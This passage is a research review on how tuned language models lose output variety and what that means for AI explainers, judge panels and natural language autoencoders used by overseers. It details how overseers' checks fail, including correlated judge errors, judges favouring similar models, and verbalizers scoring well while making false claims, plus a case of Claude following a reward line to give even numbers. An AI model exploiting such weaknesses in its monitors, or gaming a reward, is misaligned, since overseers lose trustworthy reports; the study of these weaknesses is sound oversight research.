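The reasoning model, Think, lost most of its variety during SFT, when it learned to imitate answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, kept more variety at that stage and then lost much of it in DPO. The two ended up with nearly the same variety. The comparison is imperfect because the developers started Instruct from the Think version that had already been through SFT. When Karouzos and colleagues prevented the Think models from reasoning in writing, accuracy fell on hard tasks but variety did not recover.

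RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but its quality was much lower. Its versions correctly answered 50 to 61 percent of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct.

Summarization is one of the few descriptive tasks with figures for several tuning methods. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), tuned Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. The model's summaries scored 0.46 for variety of meaning after SFT, but only 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After KTO, a third preference method, they scored 0.41. When the researchers also fine-tuned the model on news summaries, all the methods scored close to 0.30. When they trained on model-written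 summaries, SFT and DPO both scored 0.07, which is worrying for explainers trained on labels written by another model.

Preference tuning is therefore a common cause of lost variety, but a narrow set of training examples can also reduce variety earlier in training. Collapse is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match, and that further fine-tuning can correct both too little variety and too much.

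Karouzos and colleagues also found that, overall, variety of wording held steady or rose as variety of meaning fell. In story writing, the Think model's score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting distinct labels, the obvious way to measure homogenization, would not detect this narrowing, because an explainer might describe a hundred features in a hundred different phrases that all express the same two or three ideas.

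### How much of the lost variety was error

A base model's answers are varied partly because many of them are bad. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found in one pilot experiment with Llama-3-8B that the base version produced 3.15 times as many distinct meanings as the tuned version, but that the tuned version's answers scored 5.95 times higher for quality. This matters for explainers because feature labels can be wrong. If a base model labels a legal feature "sports news" one time in ten, the extra variety doesn't help an overseer.

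Shypula and colleagues therefore count only distinct answers that are good enough. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, ran the resulting programs, and treated two programs as different only if their outputs differed. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models or models with SFT alone. The tuned models' working programs resembled each other more, but there were so many more of them that the total number of different ones was higher. For example, in 100 attempts a base model might write 20 working programs, 18 of them different, while a tuned model might write 80, with 40 different.

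This is mostly good for an explainer that gets one attempt per feature, but less so for an overseer who wants to know how else a feature could be accurately described, because the correct descriptions have become more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of variety remains among correct answers alone. The share was 83 percent for following detailed instructions, 57 to 64 percent for math, 38 percent on one coding test and under 10 percent on another. The rest of the loss came from errors disappearing. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for feature labels, and this range is too wide to support a guess. The closest task may be proposing hypotheses that explain a set of observations, which is roughly what an explainer does with the passages that activate a feature. *GEAR* (2025) collected 50,340 such hypotheses from nine models, and only 35 percent were consistent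 with the observations, so a measure of variety that counted all of them would mostly count mistakes.

Similar answers also make it harder to catch an explainer's errors by asking it again. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the Olmo base model's accuracy on grade-school math by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, the same method made every model less accurate, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception the question was about. An overseer who gets the same label 16 times from a tuned explainer thus has little more evidence than after the first. A second explainer may be a better check, although "Artificial Hivemind" found that different models also tend to give similar answers.

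### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, the method introduced in Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, is a way to restore variety without retraining. The user asks for several answers, say five, with the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a tuned model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a spread of answers that resembles what the base model learned. When they directly asked models to name a US state, the models kept answering California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for all 50 states came close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text.

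In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct prompting. After DPO, the Tulu model's poems kept about 67 percent of the base model's variety with this method, compared with 24 percent with direct prompting. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

The test most relevant to explainers used 40 factual questions, each with at least 20 correct answers. Verbalized Sampling covered more of the correct answers, and nearly everything the models wrote was still correct. So, at least for simple facts, tuned models can give more correct answers than they normally do. But describing a feature is harder than naming a state, and a model asked for five labels might include bad ones if the feature has only one good description.

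The probabilities may not matter much. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how much two jokes differed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes from separate requests averaged 1.83, jokes from a plain list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. The gap between lists with and without probabilities was larger for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for every answer in a list, or somewhat worse. With or without probabilities, the main step is to ask for several answers in one request. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) likewise reports that, for airports as travel destinations, 300 separate requests gave almost no spread, while a single request for a distribution gave a rich one.

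Prompting can only recover what the model can still recognize. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. Early in training, the models favored that side by default but could still take the other when instructed to. With more training they became worse at this, and in most of the failures they could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the other side. Extra training only on telling the sides apart restored much of their ability to take the other side. Dierking and colleagues made the training deliberately one-sided and don't claim that it resembles the training of commercial models. If something similar happened to an explainer, an overseer could ask for five more labels and still not get the one the explainer no longer recognized.

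Changing the training itself may increase variety more. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) modified preference tuning and raised both reward and variety on creative tasks. Slocum and colleagues report that changing the KL penalty increased variety and improved accuracy on difficult problems.

### Descriptions and explanations

Only a few studies have looked at variety in descriptive or explanatory text, and they suggest a milder problem than the poems do. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), a base model and a tuned model completed the phrase "Grace Hopper was". Both got the facts about the computer scientist right. The base model varied its wording and sentence structure more, but a reader of the tuned model's text lost little if both gave the same facts.

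*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) compared human and model explanations of how an image could lead to an unlikely outcome. It describes the human explanations as more diverse, but the model's were more specific on average, scoring 3.46 on a five-point scale compared with 2.29 for people. About 90 percent of the model's explanations fell on the third and fourth levels. People wrote many vaguer explanations, but they also reached the highest level 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for the model. For the typical feature, labels as specific as the model's would improve on a vague one such as "plural nouns", but an overseer would miss the occasional very precise description that only a person wrote.

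People also explain the same judgment in different ways. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted human explanations of why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another into eight kinds of reasoning. For 61 percent of 1,002 sentence pairs, people who agreed on the answer had used more than one kind. Giving GPT-4o a description of the eight kinds raised its explanations' similarity to human ones from 0.56 to 0.61. This suggests that a list of things to consider can help a tuned model, but the test compared each model explanation with the closest human one, so a model that repeated a single human-like reason could have scored well.

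For feature descriptions, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest to comparing base and tuned explainers. It reports training several models to describe the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. Those that started from a base Llama of the same size did a few points better than the one that started from the tuned version. The paper attributes this to the similarity between the explainer's activations and those of the model under study, so the advantage may have nothing to do with variety. The result does show that an explainer can describe features well without preference tuning. Nobody seems to have run both kinds of explainer on the same feature dictionary and counted how many different things their accurate labels distinguish.

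## Measurements across models: whether different models describe things alike

An overseer who thinks an explainer keeps repeating the same few descriptions can try a second explainer, preferably from another company. This will help only if the second one tends to use different descriptions. Few studies compare explainers in this way, but many compare language models on open-ended requests and on exam questions, where researchers can see whether two models make the same mistakes.

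### Open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 real chatbot queries with no single right answer for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models, and their main comparisons cover 25 models, each of which answered every query 50 times. They measured how alike two answers are using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

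In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each query and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

Making sampling more random did little to vary the answers. Even at a high temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word) and with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81 percent of pairs of answers from the same model had similarity scores above 0.7, and 61 percent had scores above 0.8.

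The study also includes 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. Jiang and colleagues compared these with scores from language models, reward models and models prompted to act as judges. The automated scores tracked people's average rating less well when people disagreed with each other or rated the answers about equally good. Some labeling pipelines use a model to choose among candidate labels, and these could keep discarding one of two descriptions that people would find equally useful.

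### How much of the similarity comes from the question

Any two sensible answers to the same query share a subject, a language and usually a format, so 0.11, the typical similarity of answers to two unrelated queries, is too low a baseline for judging a score of 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8.

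This accounts for much but not all of the reported similarity, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read 2,150 of the original answers to the request for a metaphor involving time, and a river appeared in 90 percent of them. The second cluster that Jiang and colleagues had described, around weaving, covered 3 percent. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the original study collected no human answers for comparison.

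In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of 390 prompts from 23 open-weight models. The prompts were in 13 languages, and each also had about three answers written by volunteers.

| Source of two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

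By this measure, answers from different models differ by an amount about halfway between the difference among one model's repeated answers and the difference among different people's answers. An overseer would get more variety from asking a second explainer than from asking the first one again, but less than from asking a second person.

The comparison with humans is not quite fair because the models' answers were about four times as long. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and different people barely changed, but they did not report this check for pairs of different models. Some of the remaining 0.093 difference could come from a chatbot style that all the models share.

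### The same content in different words

An embedding score combines everything about a text into one number. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 separate measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance when the answers come from different models, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. If N is 1, switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again. If N is 0, different models' answers to the same prompt differ as much as answers picked at random.

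The three distances for embeddings were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, which gives an N of about 0.905. Matching the answers sentence by sentence gave an N of 0.805. N was 0.341 for BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The models thus tended to express similar content in different words. If one explainer wrote "legal text" and another "language from contracts and statutes", an overseer could mistake these for two independent descriptions.

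Whether models appear to be becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different companies moved closer together, from an average embedding distance of about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Hivemind queries, the distance fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

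Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distances between models fell by 10 percent between 2024 and 2026. But the distance measured by sentence matching rose by 9.6 percent, and in their study this measure agreed better with people's judgments of shared meaning (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for embeddings). Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive on most measures. If explainers follow the same pattern, asking the same one again is becoming less useful, and switching to another may be becoming slightly more useful.

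### Why different companies' models converge

Jiang and colleagues listed pretraining data, later training and memorization among the possible causes but did not settle on one. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the shared preferences already exist in base models and that later training brings them out. They asked three base models from different developers to complete metaphors. A bare prompt produced varied answers, but when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, as a chatbot might begin, each model favored certain metaphors. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. For time, Llama 3.1 most often chose a river and the other two a thief.

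Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including one new metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of its answers after fine-tuning. When the metaphor used an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not start using it. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

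That conclusion is too strong, because the model did learn an implausible image for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger and may well repeat an image that often. The experiments also cover only five topics. Preference tuning also contributes to the similarity. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. If the shared preferences come mostly from pretraining, using a different company's explainer would help only to a limited extent, since companies train on much of the same public text.

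### Shared mistakes

Metaphors have no correct answer, so researchers can't tell from them whether models agree because they are right. Exam questions allow this, but two accurate models will agree often simply because both know the answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call κ_p. For questions with m options each, it is

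c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The first line is the observed agreement, found by multiplying the probabilities the two models give to each option o and adding up the results. The second line is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are as accurate as the real ones, where p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the right option. Unrelated models agree if both are right or if both happen to pick the same wrong option. κ_p is 0 if the real models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 if they always agree.

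Suppose three pairs of models answer 100 questions with four options, always with full confidence:

| Pair | Accuracy of each model | Both right | Same wrong answer | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.653 | 0.365 |
| B | 60% | 50 | 28 | 0.78 | 0.413 | 0.625 |
| C | 80% | 70 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.653 | 0.192 |

The models in pair B agree as often as those in pair A, but they are much more alike because accuracy explains less of their agreement. In each of pairs A and C, both models fail on ten questions. Pair C scores lower on similarity than pair A because its models usually fail those questions in different ways.

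Goel and colleagues used κ_p to test whether judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, the better model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families tested preferred answers from their own family. A second explainer asked to check the first one's labels may therefore approve them partly because it would have written something similar.

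They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion from a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate averaged 60 percent among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another, it averaged 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

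On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Similar size also raised it. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these traits, so two strong explainers from different companies may still make many of the same errors.

Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts is weak evidence that two models are alike, because some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point and compares each pair's agreement with how strongly the same question's wrong options attract other models. Habits unrelated to content can also inflate agreement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026)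 found that, apart from overall skill, the largest common pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, though this pattern depended mostly on one very small model.

Even a reliable measure of how often models make the same exam errors would not show that they share descriptive concepts, because an exam supplies the options while an explainer has to write its own description. Two models might make the same mistake about chemistry and still describe different aspects of a feature.

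Explainers can also agree because they are all accurate. If a feature responds to plural nouns, every competent explainer should describe it that way. Agreement matters for narrowing only when a feature has several accurate descriptions and explainers all give the same one, while people would give different ones. None of these studies tested such cases.

### The case for and against panels

Many developers already combine several models into a panel of judges and take the majority vote. The usual way to estimate what a panel adds is

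n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. With ρ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. On this task and two related ones, the corresponding figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8. The panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points on one task and lost to it on the other two.

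Newer models from competing companies have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | n_eff | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
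| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Some of the errors that strong judges share may be mistakes in the answer key, since judges that answer those items correctly would all be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small study of GPT and Claude models, lists flawed questions as one possible reason for shared wrong answers.

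The results still suggest that an overseer looking for a different perspective might do better to add an older or smaller explainer than another company's flagship, although it would probably produce more bad labels. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three Gemini models were, while the correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding weak judges doubled the panel's independent evidence. The three-model panel was more accurate than this mixed panel on RewardBench, but on a second dataset about safe answers the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 percent against 69.0 for the next best.

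Majority voting may be the wrong way to use such a panel, because it can discard a good answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, though some of that is luck, since there were many models and few options.

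With legal questions, nobody can find that answer without already knowing the law. But an overseer with several candidate labels for a feature can test each one against the texts that activate the feature, and keep a minority label if it predicts them best. For fact-checking, *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly proposes checking a claim against sources when a panel's agreement looks unreliable. Such checks make a panel useful even if most of its members share a mistake, as long as one of them proposes something better.

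Rewording the request is easy, but it seems to shift answers among existing ideas more than it adds new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. The most effective prompts cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 34 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

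## Training experiments: where a model that describes activations gets its words

Anyone who prompts a finished explainer can only guess where its most frequent descriptions came from, but researchers who train one can change its training text and see which words it still uses. Such experiments became practical in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method and training code for the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's internal state in whole paragraphs.

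### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder, and the software inserts the activation there, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The activation reconstructor then estimates the original activation from the text alone.

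The two models train together to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖ is the distance between them. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstruction.

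Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the text and always guesses the average activation, h̄. If that system's error is 0.50 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

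A verbalizer can in principle use any word in the language, whereas an SAE is limited to a fixed dictionary. However, the loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

### Claude's summaries and the penalty for leaving them

The first of two additions that keep the text readable is a warm start. An untrained verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write a short analysis of each. The verbalizer learned to produce the analysis from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

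The prompt asked Claude to imagine a language model reading the passage and to name the four or five features that the model would most rely on to predict the next words. Claude never saw the activations, so the verbalizer first learned to describe a model's internal state from Claude's guesses, which in practice mostly describe the passage.

The other addition is a KL penalty, as in preference tuning, which keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned in the warm start.

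After training, the verbalizers still wrote in short paragraphs with topic headings, as Claude had in its summaries. The prompt had also told Claude to end by describing the last words of the passage, and the trained verbalizers still tend to end with a paragraph that begins "Final token".

It is harder to tell whether Claude's choice of subjects survived too. The prompt suggested ten kinds of features, all of them properties of a text, such as syntax, genre, tone and repeated phrases. None concerns what a model wants or what it believes about its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They used mostly ordinary documents and few chats for this stage, hoping to give Claude less to second-guess.

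### Experiments that changed the starting text

In the summer of 2026, researchers used the published code to train several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start. In one run they added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every summary. The verbalizer learned to write it every time. Reinforcement learning then removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps.

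In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9 percent of the verbalizer's descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6 percent after 200. So Claude can't easily pass on an irrelevant opinion in this way, even when the opinion is part of the description.

False statements were much more durable. The researchers told Claude to write untrue statements related to the passage. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 check the verbalizer's claims against new passages, and counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the results as evidence that training for reconstruction does not remove false claims.

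| Starting text | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. An overseer choosing between them by FVE would have almost no reason to prefer the more truthful one.

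A quick follow-up run started from quotations instead of descriptions. The verbalizer first learned, poorly, to copy the last 64 tokens of the passage, then went through the same reinforcement learning. It ended with an FVE of 0.67 and wrote loose imitations of each passage. Given a passage about paleo recipes, for instance, it wrote rambling text about a paleo cookbook. Whether a verbalizer analyzes or imitates a text seems to depend on its starting examples, because both styles score about the same.

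These runs used one small model and a fifth of the documents in the original recipe, and an AI judge decided what was plausible. Even the normal verbalizer was far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so larger NLAs might depend less on their starting text. The Opus 4.6 NLA also had a lower FVE, about 0.61, despite its greater accuracy, which is another sign that a higher FVE does not mean truer descriptions.

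### Why useless words disappear and false ones stay

The formula for preference tuning also applies to the verbalizer, with the warm-started version replacing the base model and reconstruction quality serving as the reward. Training should multiply the odds of one description over another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty.

The Carthage sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information about any of them. It also used up part of each description's 150-token limit. Suppose the verbalizer initially includes the sentence in 99 percent of descriptions, and descriptions without it receive a reward 10β higher. The formula then predicts that the sentence will remain in less than half a percent of descriptions.

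If a true description and a false one reconstruct the activation equally well, the exponential equals 1 and their proportions do not change. A verbalizer whose descriptions start out 99 percent false should therefore stay 99 percent false. This is only a rough guide, because the formula treats the reconstructor as fixed, which it isn't. In the experiment, the share of plausible claims fell in one run and rose in the other, so reinforcement learning evidently did not consistently push the verbalizer toward true descriptions.

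A false description can work as well as a true one because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer describes every passage about Latin American textiles as being about Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn to take fishing villages as a sign of textiles. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for private codes of this kind in small artificial worlds where the content of every activation was known, and found them in all five standard training runs. The false wording lost most of its effect when a separately trained reconstructor read the same text, while true claims kept theirs.

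Private codes probably don't explain most of the false claims in the released NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions of Claude's activations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and each change lowered the FVE only slightly. A code based on particular wording should not have survived translation. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions from a released Qwen NLA, and the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as swapping in the description of an unrelated activation would.

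A simpler explanation is that false details often fit the theme of the text. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The name was wrong, but it still indicated to the reconstructor that the text was about Korean history. Deleting the name would lose that information, while replacing it with the name of another Korean chronicle would change very little.

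Dingeto's audit of a released Qwen NLA fits this account. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because even when an activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28 percent of the time. Masking the content words, however, ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstructor depends on words about the right subject but mostly not on whether the claims are true.

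Some of the score may also come from a small part of the text that is nearly always correct. When Claude wrote false statements for the Qwen experiment, it still usually quoted the last words of the passage accurately. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's summaries, which describes those last words, reached an FVE of 0.67. If so, falsehoods in the other paragraphs would have little effect on the verbalizer's reward.

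### Rewarding accuracy makes descriptions vaguer

An obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for making accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.8 judging which claims were accurate. Penalizing false claims throughout training reduced their number, but apparently by making the verbalizer's wording vaguer and more tentative.

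One test passage announced an event run by a university's Korean language program, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer described a student group at UC Berkeley that promoted a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago and organized cultural lunches. The verbalizer trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event or presentation, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture.

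The new description is more accurate, since nearly every specific detail in the old one was wrong. But it would also fit a lecture, a film night or a graduation ceremony at any Korean department. If a verbalizer described all of these events the same way, an overseer could not tell them apart, as with the features that share the label "plural nouns".

Penalizing false claims can make a verbalizer vaguer if most of its guesses about details are wrong. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64 percent of claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of those about other details. Suppose a judge gives one point for a true claim and takes one away for a false one. A claim about a theme then earns 0.28 points on average, and a claim about a named entity loses 0.44. The verbalizer could raise its score by learning to name entities correctly,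 but learning not to name them is easier.

*Cornell* might not be recoverable from the activation. In that case, "a university" is the most specific description a verbalizer could give without guessing, and the lost variety would consist of errors, as it partly did for tuned chat models. If the activation did contain the name, the description would have lost real information. Bazzani and Mossing did not separate the two cases.

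They found a better compromise by training normally for 500 steps and adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, while the judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. For this phase, they also instructed the judge to give almost no credit to true but uninformative statements. After the accuracy phase, however, the verbalizer less often mentioned concepts that Bazzani and Mossing had artificially added to the model's activations in a separate test.

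Other tools that read activations have the same trade-off. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that these models often give answers too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently make things up when pushed to be specific.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

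A verbalizer could mislead an overseer about the model even if all its claims about the text were true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) bases its argument on the difference between a description identifying an activation, which means giving enough information to pick it out, and explaining what the activation does in the model.

In their example, a description has two parts. The first is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words in the first part. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change. But an overseer would mainly want to know about the model's decision.

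The added claim might affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score would then reward the claim for moving the reconstruction in the right direction, which a false claim with similar wording could do just as well. A good score therefore wouldn't show that the claim is true.

Denamganaï tested a simpler version of the argument on a released Qwen NLA, with the reconstructor standing in for a human overseer. The reconstructor read two descriptions, and the one that produced the reconstruction closer to the real activation won. The verbalizer's description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won only 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies of itself in which another model had changed one claim. With 35 conversations, the 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 73 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

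In one case, the altered copy only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". On average, changes of this kind increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a change in the facts.

The test probably understates how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. It treats the verbalizer's description as true, but many claims in NLA descriptions are false. If the original claim was already wrong, the altered copy only replaced one error with another, and there was no reason to expect either version to do better. All the altered claims were about the conversation, so the experiment does not directly test claims about what a model plans or intends. Denamganaï points out that claims about the conversation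 should be the easier kind, since anyone can check them by reading it.

### Replies from editing, SAE features and themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated a high FVE as proof that a description is right, and they checked their main findings by other means. One was to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changed accordingly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit, a likely rhyme for the next line. The researchers then:

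1. Changed every mention of the rabbit, and the words that went with it, to suit a mouse.
2. Had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations.
3. Added the difference between those two activations to Claude's own activation at that point.

Claude stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the intended rhyme, "mouse" or "house".

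That edit contained the word Claude then wrote, so it might just have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had been asked for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions gave a reward for even ones, and it usually answered with an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change of the same kind.

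Šekrst and Geld accept these results but credit the intervention, because Claude's behavior confirmed the description. They add that a change toward "penalized" might have worked like a new instruction, so the experiment doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards. This seems right, but the word "reward" still led the researchers to something in the model that influenced its answer, and an overseer could not have run the test without a word like that to start from.

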